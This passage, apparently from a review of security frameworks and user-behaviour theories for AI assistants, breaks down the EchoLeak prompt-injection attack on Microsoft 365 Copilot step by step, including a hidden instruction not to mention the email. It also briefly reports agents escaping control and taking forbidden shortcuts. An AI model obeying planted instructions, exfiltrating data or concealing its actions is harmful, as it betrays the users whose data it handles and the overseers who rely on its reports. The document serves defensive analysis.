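For $q = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. It is 14% for 15 attempts and 95% for 300. An attacker with a script can send 300 emails almost as easily as one, so a 1% success rate gives little protection unless something limits the number of attempts.

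The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10, has no input for $n$. FIRST, the non-profit that owns the system, describes its base ratings as "constant over time and across user environments". The rating closest to a success rate is attack complexity, which in version 3.1 is either low or high. "Low" means the attacker can expect repeatable success. A scorer could reasonably choose "high" for an attack that succeeds once in 100 attempts, even though the attack is easy for anyone who can repeat it unnoticed.

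Some attacks on conventional software are also unreliable. To exploit a race condition, an attacker has to act within a brief interval and may need many tries. CVSS version 4.0 allows for this with a metric called attack requirements, which Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists as either none or present. That is an improvement, but an attack that works one time in three would get the same rating as one that works one time in 10,000.

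The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false. Suppose the average success rate is 1% because one mailbox in 100 is always vulnerable and the others never are. An attacker who makes 100 attempts on one randomly chosen mailbox then has only a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, while one who makes a single attempt on each of 100 randomly chosen mailboxes still has about a 63% chance. In general, if the success rate varies between targets but stays fixed for each one, repeated attempts on a single target are less likely to produce a success than the formula predicts.

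An attacker can succeed more often than the formula predicts by learning from failures, or less often if the operator blocks suspicious senders. The adaptive attacker that beat Claude Opus 4.5 on 4.7% of first attempts would have succeeded within 100 attempts 99% of the time if the attempts were independent, but the measured figure was 63%. Suppliers therefore need to measure success over many attempts directly, against both one target and many, and repeat the measurement when the model changes.

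### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found EchoLeak, the email attack mentioned earlier on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's email and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, break the attack into steps and match each one to controls in NIST's existing catalogue:

| Step | Obstacle it overcame | Existing controls |
|---|---|---|
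| The email words its instructions as a request to the employee | a classifier for prompt injection | input validation, spam protection, monitoring |
| Copilot retrieves the email while answering a question about company data | none that kept outside mail apart from company data | least privilege |
| Copilot's answer includes a link with the secret in its address | a filter that missed one style of link | information-flow enforcement, boundary protection, monitoring |
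| The answer presents the link as an image, which the app loads automatically | the need for a click | information-flow enforcement, boundary protection, monitoring |
| The address passes through a Microsoft Teams service | a list of approved domains | information-flow enforcement, boundary protection, monitoring |
| The email tells Copilot not to mention it | the user's chance of noticing | audit records |

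Microsoft fixed its servers in May and published the flaw in June as CVE-2025-32711. It reported no known attacks on customers.

The record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, gives two severity scores. Microsoft's is 9.3, and the one from NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is 7.5. Both treat the attack as remote and simple, with no account or user action required, which gives an exploitability value of 3.9. Both also rate the loss of confidentiality as high. But Microsoft judged that the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component ("scope changed") and that there was a small loss of integrity, while NVD accepted neither. The impact values are therefore 4.7 and 3.6. CVSS adds impact to exploitability, multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the scope changed, and rounds up:

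$$1.08 \times (4.7+3.9) \approx 9.29 \rightarrow 9.3, \qquad 3.6+3.9=7.5.$$

With a changed scope but no loss of integrity, the score would be 8.6. More than half of the gap therefore comes from whether scorers treat the user's mailbox as part of Copilot or as a separate system that Copilot can reach. CVSS 4.0 rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems, but scorers still have to decide where the vulnerable system ends.

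A security team can see at once from the scores that a stranger could steal confidential data over the internet without a password. But the "no user interaction" rating is debatable. Reddy and Gujral's threat model assumes that the employee sometimes asks Copilot a question, and nothing leaks until then. If this counted as user interaction, Microsoft's score of 9.3 would fall to 8.2. The "passive" interaction rating in version 4.0 seems to fit better.

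Neither score accounts for how often the email worked or how much a particular employee's Copilot could read. The entry has no version number because Microsoft runs the service, so customers can't compare their version with a fixed one and have to take Microsoft's word for the repair. The database also lists a separate estimate of the chance that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026, 18 months after the fix, that estimate was 7.2%, higher than for about 94% of catalogued flaws, even though customers had nothing left to patch.

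Even the type of flaw was hard to record. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, classed the flaw as command injection. The current record puts it in a broader category, for output that a later component misinterprets, although the standard list of weaknesses has had an entry for language-model prompts since 2024.

The score also treats EchoLeak as one flaw, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a combination of an outsider's email, access to company data, a model that follows instructions in retrieved text and a way to send the data out. Closing that last route stops this attack but doesn't change how the model treats the next email. The paper finds a related combination in ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. In that attack, OpenAI's servers sent the request to the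 attacker's site, so a company monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing.

Copilot had a similar problem before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw, found by researchers in February 2024 and fixed by Microsoft that July, in which an email made Copilot hide inbox data in a link that the user then clicked. In October 2025, STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) listed another Copilot disclosure flaw with the same ratings and 9.3 score as EchoLeak. Its one-sentence summary doesn't explain the mechanism, so it may not be related. The 2024 flaw and EchoLeak still show that closing a CVE entry doesn't necessarily remove the underlying weakness.

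### Scores and reports made for AI

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, has drafted an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. In version 0.5, from 2025, an assessor rates ten properties of an agent, including its autonomy, use of tools, memory and unpredictability. Each gets 0, 0.5 or 1, and the total is the agentic risk score $R$. The final score is

$$\frac{\text{CVSS base score} + R}{2} \times M,$$

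where $M$ is lower if nobody is known to have exploited the flaw.

The ten ratings make assessors consider things that CVSS leaves out, but averaging $R$ with the CVSS score nearly always makes the most severe flaws look milder. An agent's autonomy raises the score only when $R$ is higher than the CVSS score. If an assessor gave Copilot an $R$ of 5 (an illustrative figure), EchoLeak's 9.3 would fall to about 7.2, even with $M = 1$. The formula also counts unpredictability as a general property of the agent and doesn't use the attack's measured success rate.

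Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, concentrate on how outsiders report problems with general-purpose AI. They use the word "flaw" for safety failures and other unwanted effects as well as security holes, so a report could cover the message about the tumour although nobody attacked the assistant. They make three proposals:

- Researchers should use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct.
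- Suppliers should accept reports on a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith.
- A shared system should pass each report to every organisation it may affect, because a jailbreak found on one company's model often works on another's.

This fits AI better than a CVE entry for one product. A standard form could also record how many attempts were made and how many succeeded, which would make engineers less likely to reject a real flaw after failing to reproduce it 20 times. Sorting the reports is the hard part, because a supplier that invites complaints about any unwanted output could receive thousands, many of them disagreements about what the model should say.

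### STRIDE and the email assistant

Scores and reports apply to flaws that somebody has already found. Threat modelling looks for them at the design stage. STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, takes its name from six kinds of threat. An analyst draws a diagram of the system, marks where data crosses from untrusted to trusted parts, and looks for each threat there. Applied to the email assistant, it gives the following results:

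| Threat | Example | How well the category fits |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (pretending to be someone) | The assistant takes text in a stranger's email for a message from the user's manager | Well, but checking the sender's account doesn't stop it |
| Tampering (unauthorised changes) | A hostile email plants a false entry in the assistant's memory | Well for stored data, poorly for a distorted summary |
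| Repudiation (denying an action) | The user denies sending a message that the log attributes to her account | Well, if the log also records which email prompted the action |
| Information disclosure | The assistant puts private mail into a web address | Well |
| Denial of service | An email sets off endless reasoning | Well for delays, poorly for useless answers |
| Elevation of privilege | A stranger uses the assistant's access to the user's files | Well, as a case of the confused deputy |

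STRIDE is useful here because it directs attention to logs and memory, which a team worried only about prompts might forget. Its main weakness is that its diagram can show the boundary between the internet and the mailbox but not the most important boundary, which is inside the context window. A single email can also cause every kind of harm STRIDE lists, just as it can cause every kind in the CIA triad.

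Some failures don't fit any of the six categories in the table. A subscriber who gets bomb-making instructions from a chatbot has misused the service, but not necessarily in any of those six ways. And there is no attacker when an assistant deletes 400 messages because someone told it to "tidy up".

MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base from the US non-profit MITRE, sorts attacks on AI by the attacker's tactics, such as gaining access or taking data out. It suits a team that wants to rehearse an attack like EchoLeak from start to finish. OWASP's lists rank the ten most important risks for an application. They are quick to use but don't replace analysing a particular design.

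Cisco's framework is the most ambitious of these. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang et al., 2025) combines 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques with 25 categories of harmful content. Chang and colleagues argue that attackers mix the two, for example by using prompt injection to get past a content filter and steal training data at the same time. They also add accountability to the usual security goals, because agents act with permissions that people have given them. Because the framework includes harmful content, it covers the bomb-making instructions, which STRIDE does not.

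Chang and colleagues rate their own Cisco framework "yes" on all seven dimensions they compare, including content safety, supply chains and multi-agent systems. No other framework in the comparison gets more than one "yes". But Cisco chose the dimensions and scored the frameworks, and a longer list isn't evidence that its users prevent more attacks. Chang and colleagues also assign each technique to one objective, though they accept that techniques often serve several. They put direct prompt injection under "goal hijacking", for example, but an attacker might use it to steal data. An analyst could start with STRIDE, use ATLAS or Cisco's list to find attacks that STRIDE misses, and manually add harms that can occur without an attacker.

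### NIST's control overlays

An overlay adapts a general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. NIST's January 2026 outline covers 11 sample controls for predictive AI, adding guidance on how to apply each one but leaving the wording of the requirements unchanged. For vulnerability scanning, NIST also sets the timing, which organisations normally choose for themselves. They should scan when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk.

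The requirements are unaltered, but the guidance on them changes. Least privilege now extends to training pipelines and AI agents, which should have their own identities. In the guidance on analysing the impact of changes, NIST warns that a minor configuration change could significantly alter a model's behaviour. Six of the 11 controls also go beyond NIST's standard set for systems of moderate importance, so an organisation that already meets that set would have more to do. NIST proposes 48 further controls, including differential privacy and provenance, and asks whether it should add any that the catalogue lacks.

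These examples are only weak evidence that the catalogue suits generative AI. One piece of guidance is to check incoming data for system commands, much as software detects SQL injection. This is reasonable for a form full of numbers, but harder to apply to the email assistant because, as described earlier, English has no grammar separating commands from other text.

NIST has yet to publish the harder overlays, which cover generative assistants and agents. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reported that NIST planned a public draft of the first overlay in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. On 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still offered only the 2025 concept paper and the January outline, so NIST hadn't yet shown which controls it would keep or change for these systems.

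### More of the same process, or a different unit?

Supporters of the existing process can point to EchoLeak. Researchers reported it privately, Microsoft fixed it before publication, and the CVE entry gave it a common name. Three of the six steps in the attack exploited ordinary weaknesses in how the app handled links, images and approved domains. Supporters can also point out that the scoring system is extensible. SecurityWeek reported that CVSS 3.1 introduced an official method for adding metrics, for example on privacy or safety, so a success rate over 100 attempts could be added.

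Critics of this view think the process counts separate bugs and misses the cause they share. Zhang and colleagues, in their review of the move from generated content to action, argue that prompt injection and tool poisoning result from a change in how people deploy models. On that account, defences designed for systems that only turn inputs into outputs no longer fully apply.

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. The agent is the source of the incident rather than its target, as a system would be in an ordinary cybersecurity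 incident. The agencies treat actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so EchoLeak wouldn't count as a control incident. The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents probably would, because no outsider directed it.

NIST combines the two views. In a report quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it warns that response procedures for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Yet it plans to update its existing guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions.

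This division makes sense, but it doesn't clearly cover flaws that fall between a bug and an incident. In EchoLeak, a Teams service could be used to send out stolen data, which is a specific fault that suits a CVE entry. The model's tendency to follow instructions in strangers' emails is closer to a failure rate, which a supplier should measure for each release and number of attempts. The CVE Program's definition has no threshold at which such a rate becomes a vulnerability, so a supplier that lowers the rate from 5% to 0.2% can't tell from the definition whether the flaw still counts as one.

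## Theories of how people respond to security threats

Suppliers can reduce an assistant's failures but not eliminate them, so they have to rely partly on users. They ask people to check important answers, and employers tell staff which data they may not enter. Information systems researchers mostly use two theories to predict whether people follow such instructions. Protection motivation theory, from psychology, explains why people protect themselves against a threat. Deterrence theory, from criminology, explains why people obey rules that carry a penalty.

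### Protection motivation theory

Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975 to explain how frightening messages change people's attitudes, and later extended it to threats of any kind. As Haag, Siponen and Liu (2021), in *Protection Motivation Theory in Information Systems Security Research*, describe it, a person who learns of a threat judges both the threat and the available protection. Suppose a woman reads that criminals could lock her photographs and demand a ransom. Five beliefs affect whether she makes a backup:

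- Severity: how bad it would be to lose the photographs.
- Vulnerability: how likely she is to lose them if she does nothing.
- Response efficacy: whether a backup would really save them.
- Self-efficacy: whether she could make one.
- Response cost: how much time, money and trouble it would take.

A typical study asks people to rate statements about these beliefs and about what they intend to do, then fits an equation such as

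$$\text{intention} = b_0 + b_1\,\text{severity} + b_2\,\text{vulnerability} + b_3\,\text{response efficacy} + b_4\,\text{self-efficacy} - b_5\,\text{cost}.$$

The theory predicts that $b_1$ to $b_5$ are all positive. Rogers's full model also includes the rewards of unsafe behaviour, and reactions such as denial, which reduce worry but not danger. If people feel unable to protect themselves, a more alarming warning can strengthen these reactions.

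Haag and colleagues reviewed 67 papers from 2005 to 2017. About three-quarters of them used a single survey, and only 3% used a field experiment. No paper tested the full model, and 6% looked at denial or similar reactions.

In two later meta-analyses, beliefs about the protection mattered most. *A Test of Protection Motivation Theory in the Information Security Literature* (Mou, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) combined 92 studies and found support for severity, response efficacy and self-efficacy, mixed support for vulnerability, and none for cost. *Examining the differential effectiveness of fear appeals in information security management* (2023), which covers 383 studies, also found no effect of cost as researchers currently measure it. But the rewards of unsafe behaviour strongly reduced people's motivation to protect themselves. Giving up a reward is a kind of cost, so the usual survey questions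 may not measure cost well.

The second meta-analysis also gives fear a central role. Haag and colleagues are more doubtful, because the only brain-imaging study in their review found that security warnings didn't frighten people. Some survey questions meant to measure fear instead ask whether the person's computer might have malware.

Researchers disagree about what a test of protection motivation theory must include. *Protection Motivation Theory in Information Security Behavior Research* (Siponen, Rönkkö and colleagues, 2024) rejects an influential recommendation that every study should test the full theory, measure fear and record actual behaviour. It defends studying parts of the theory separately or combining them with other theories. This is reasonable for testing a single relationship in the theory, but a study that measures only intentions can't show that anyone became safer.

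### Deterrence theory

Deterrence theory goes back to Thomas Hobbes, Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham. It holds that a punishment deters people if it is certain, severe enough and quick. In a simplified version, an employee breaks a rule only if

$$B > pS,$$

where $B$ is the benefit to her, $p$ the probability of punishment and $S$ the cost of the punishment. Suppose pasting a customer list into an unapproved chatbot saves her work worth £50, and a formal warning would cost her the equivalent of £2,000. If she expects a 1% chance of punishment, the expected penalty is £20 and she pastes the list. At 5% it is £100 and she doesn't. A long delay before the punishment would make it count for less.

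*Common Misunderstandings of Deterrence Theory in Information Systems Research* (Siponen, Soliman and Vance, 2022) sets out deterrence theory's assumptions about the act, the actor and the punishment. Under the theory, people must know the rule and accept it as justified. They are self-interested, and they learn to obey by being punished or by seeing others punished. The effect of a punishment depends on how they experience it, and an unjustified punishment can backfire.

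The evidence for deterrence theory is weaker than its popularity suggests. Siponen and colleagues found 67 empirical tests, of which 26 fully supported a deterrent effect, 27 partly supported it and 14 didn't support it. Only one of the 67 was a field experiment on actual policy violations. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* lists 53 publications from 2000 to 2022, and 49 of them rely entirely on self-reports. Some results even contradict the theory, such as two surveys by Herath and Rao in which employees who expected harsher punishment were less inclined to comply.

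In *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior*, Jiang, Siponen and colleagues (2023) followed employees after their organisation introduced internet monitoring. At first, employees did less personal browsing at work, partly because they worried about sanctions, and less voluntary work to help the organisation. Four months later, only the drop in voluntary work remained. In an earlier field study by Hensel and Kacprzak, punishing some employees changed the behaviour of both punished and unpunished colleagues for at least three months, though the study had no control group. Monitoring without visible punishment may stop deterring employees because they learn that breaking the rules has no consequences.

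### Predictors that change with the threat

In *Generally Speaking, Context Matters*, Aurigemma and Mattson asked whether one model can explain compliance with a whole security policy. They reviewed 25 papers from leading journals, 23 of which were intended to generalise across all or many security behaviours. They then tested whether such generalisation holds by asking the same people about several threats.

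In their first survey, 254 military and civilian staff of the US Department of Defense answered questions about the policy in general, removable drives, phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing information) and tailgating (following somebody through a secure door). The table shows how strongly each belief was linked to the intention to comply. A dash means the link wasn't statistically significant.

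| Belief | Policy in general | Removable drives | Phishing | Tailgating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the threat | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 | – |
| Vulnerability | – | – | – | – |
| Response efficacy | 0.11 | – | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Self-efficacy | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Certainty of punishment | 0.11 | – | – | – |
| Severity of punishment | – | 0.11 | – | 0.12 |

The protection motivation beliefs explained about a third of the variation in intentions for every threat. Beliefs about punishment explained 15.5% of the variation for tailgating and only 5.5% for phishing.

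Some of these differences could be due to chance, since one link can narrowly reach significance while a similar one narrowly misses it. Aurigemma and Mattson therefore compared the links directly. Self-efficacy mattered significantly more for drives and tailgating than for phishing, but none of the differences in the punishment rows was significant. The manuscript's comparisons for the other three beliefs about protection repeat the figures for a different theory, evidently by mistake, so they can't be used here.

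The second survey, of 231 employees and students at a private university, used short scenarios about locking a workstation and sharing a password. Of the protection motivation beliefs, vulnerability had the strongest link for both actions, though it had no significant links in the first survey. Severity of punishment mattered for locking a workstation but not for sharing a password, and this time the difference was significant. The two surveys differ in their participants, questions and threats, so comparisons within each survey are more reliable than comparisons between them. Both surveys had response rates below 20%.

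If results don't transfer from phishing to removable drives, researchers shouldn't assume they transfer to chatbots. This is also a reason not to treat "safe use of AI" as one behaviour. Looking up a citation, keeping customer data out of a prompt and noticing that an assistant has followed instructions in a stranger's email require different knowledge and effort. The five beliefs may still be the right ones to ask about, but researchers have to measure again how much each one matters for each action.

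### The survey of 789 AI users

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI risks and resilience*, applied protection motivation theory to generative AI users. They surveyed 789 users from Prolific, an online panel, about fabricated answers and privacy. They added new measures for the risk of fabrication and for protecting privacy through a system's settings.

Concerns about privacy and fabrication were both associated with a more negative attitude to AI. People concerned about privacy reported protecting their data, while those concerned about fabrication reported checking information. This difference fits Aurigemma and Mattson's argument that each threat needs its own model. Checking information was the only protective behaviour that significantly changed the link between users' attitudes and their intention to keep using AI. Lee and colleagues suggest that awareness of the risks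 may not deter people from using AI if they take precautions.

The survey shows that the theory's concepts can produce sensible patterns when applied to generative AI. But people who already check facts might worry more because they notice more fabrications, and a survey can't rule this out. No one tested whether the checks people reported caught errors.

Another survey, *Understanding acceptance and resistance toward generative AI technologies* (2025), combined protection motivation theory with two other theories to study whether 407 college students accept or resist generative AI. This is a different question from whether people who already use it do so safely.

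Research on people still seems to be a small part of the field. *Application of Generative AI in Information Security Research* (Aro-Sati, Karlsson and colleagues) reports preliminary findings from a literature review, in which only a minority of studies considered human involvement or organisational questions.

### Threats that users can't see

Protection motivation theory assumes that people feel at least some concern before they consider how to protect themselves. Haag and colleagues point out that digital threats are harder to grasp than threats to health because they are invisible and less familiar. A successful attacker may also deliberately hide. In EchoLeak, for example, the hostile email included an instruction for Microsoft's assistant not to mention the email.

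Fabricated answers are at least visible on the screen, but the user has to recognise them as fabricated. Suppose an assistant makes mistakes in 8% of its answers and a user notices a quarter of these, so she sees mistakes in 2% of answers. A newer model makes mistakes in 6% of its answers but words them so convincingly that she notices only one in ten, or 0.6% of answers. She may then check less than she should, because the error rate she sees has fallen by 70% while the true rate has fallen by only a quarter.

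People's answers to survey questions about perceived vulnerability may reflect news stories or luck more than actual risk. Researchers could compare each person's estimate with a measured error rate on the tasks that person does. Haag and colleagues similarly recommend testing what people know about security instead of asking how much they know, since overconfident people give misleading answers.

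Fabrication isn't likely to disappear soon. *New sources of inaccuracy* argues that it will persist as long as models work by predicting the next token. The paper also cites a 2025 survey in which at least 46% of Americans reported using AI tools to look for information.

### Checking a fluent message

"Check for errors" can mean looking for signs within the text, such as bad spelling or an odd tone, or comparing the text with an independent source. Fluent AI writing makes the first method much less useful but does not weaken the second. A reader can still look up a citation, and an employee who gets an urgent payment request can still call the supplier on a number she already has, however well the email imitates the supplier's style.

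The theory doesn't distinguish a good check from a useless one, because response efficacy is only the user's belief that a check works. A user who trusts herself to spot clumsy phrasing should be as motivated to check as one who telephones the supplier, and she may score higher on self-efficacy. Experience might not correct her because, as Haag and colleagues explain, users can't easily test whether a precaution reduced the danger. Some tools display their own success rate, but users then have to trust that figure.

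Independent checks also take more effort. To verify a summary of a 60-page contract, a user may have to read much of the contract, which removes most of the reason for having a summary. The meta-analyses found no effect of cost, which includes time and effort as well as money, but their studies mostly concern precautions such as installing software or following a policy. The finding may not apply to a check that users have to repeat with every answer.

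The usual surveys are also poorly suited to phishing because they measure intentions, and few victims intend to click on a phishing email. They click because they think it is an ordinary one, so neither their intentions nor the threat of punishment explains much about the mistake. This limits what can be learned from findings like that of Shahbaznezhad and colleagues (2021), in which employees who expected monitoring reported less intention to click on a phishing email.

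Field experiments can avoid this by measuring what people do. *Protecting Against Threats to Information Security* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses data from 1,383 people who faced possible attacks on their email. Researchers could test AI-written phishing by sending staff harmless imitations, randomly assigning each person a human-written or AI-written version, and counting clicks and reports. Both versions would need to use the same information about the recipient. Otherwise, a higher click rate might come from better research on the victim, which AI also makes easier, rather than better prose. To test protection motivation theory as well, the researchers would have to measure the five beliefs beforehand.

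### Unapproved AI tools at work

Employees have long used software that their employer hasn't approved, a practice known as shadow IT. Silic and colleagues surveyed employees about shadow IT in 2017, before today's chatbots, and found that none of formal sanctions, colleagues' disapproval or shame reduced their intention to use it. Entering company data into an unapproved chatbot seems similar enough that these deterrents may not work there either, though Aurigemma and Mattson's findings are a reason to test the result again.

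Several conditions for deterrence are only weakly met when employees use generative AI. A company can monitor its own network, but it can't easily detect an employee who photographs a document with her own phone and uploads the picture to a chatbot. Employees who break a rule usually mean no harm, and they may not know they are breaking it, for instance if an update adds an AI feature to a program the company approved years ago.

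Researchers disagree about whether deterrence works on well-meaning employees. Some argue that the theory concerns crime and antisocial behaviour, and Guo and colleagues found that sanctions didn't affect attitudes towards violations such as using public Wi-Fi for work. Siponen and colleagues argue that deterrence can still work in such cases, because many other studies of harmless violations found some effect. They also see no reason why a theory designed for crime can't explain lesser offences.

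Protection motivation theory is also hard to apply to this case, because the leak mainly harms the employer or its customers. Mou and colleagues found that the relationships the theory predicts were generally weaker at work than in people's private lives. Haag and colleagues suggest asking employees in messages to take the perspective of others who would be harmed, though they found no security study that had tested this.

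The finding about rewards may be more useful. If people use a forbidden chatbot because it saves them an hour a day, an approved tool that saves nearly as much removes most of the reward for breaking the rule. An employer could test this by introducing the approved tool in some departments before others and measuring how much data employees send to unapproved services.

### Punishment for an agent's actions

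Suppose an employee asks the email assistant to "send Priya the figures", and it sends the whole payroll file to a different Priya outside the company. The employer could punish the employee, but she didn't choose the recipient and may not have known that the assistant could open the file. Punishment might make her supervise the assistant more closely, but it might also make her stop using it or hide the next mistake, which would be worse for security. This is consistent with deterrence theory, under which punishment can backfire when people consider it unjustified.

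It makes more sense to hold an employee responsible for choices she controlled, such as turning off a confirmation step against company policy. An administrator could likewise be held responsible for granting excessive permissions, and a supplier for shipping a product with a known fault. Each can know the rule, foresee a penalty and act differently. The employer would need records showing who made each choice, because otherwise the punishment is neither certain nor clearly fair.

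Deterrence theory applies poorly to the assistant itself. Deterrence works when someone who can still break a rule decides that it isn't worth the risk. Penalising unwanted actions during training may make them rarer, but it does so by changing the model's weights. If an operator writes in the system prompt that leaks will lead to deletion, the assistant's behaviour might change, as it might with any instruction, but this wouldn't show that the assistant fears deletion or weighs it against a benefit. One agent also can't learn from another's punishment unless somebody puts the event into its context or training data.

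### Agents as insiders

Security teams already plan for insiders, such as employees who misuse the access their organisation gave them. *Going beyond deterrence* (2022) reports that insiders are connected with nearly a third to half of major breaches. Like an insider, an AI agent has valid credentials and knowledge of internal systems, so defences that only keep outsiders out won't stop it.

Many controls on insiders also work without any theory of how people think. A company can require two people to approve a large payment, keep logs that the person under review can't edit, and withdraw access when a job ends. These controls can also restrict an AI agent, provided the second approver isn't another agent that the first can influence. The July 2026 escape at OpenAI supports comparing agents to insiders, because it started inside the company.

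The comparison between AI agents and insiders fails where insider research depends on motives. *Going beyond deterrence* defines insider computer abuse as unauthorised and deliberate misuse, and bases its theory on the abuser's motives as well as the organisation's controls. An agent that leaks a file because it obeyed a hostile email is closer to a confused deputy than to a disloyal employee. Even an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut to finish its task may not have anything like a grievance or a debt, so a manager can't look for the usual warning signs. Better pay or fairer treatment might make an employee less likely to turn against the company, but neither has an obvious counterpart for an agent.

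Dishonest employees and harmful agents also require different remedies. Dismissing an employee removes that person's judgement and access from the company, but replacing an agent with another copy of the same model and the same permissions restores the original risk. The company has to change the model, its instructions or its permissions for every copy, including any already working in other departments.
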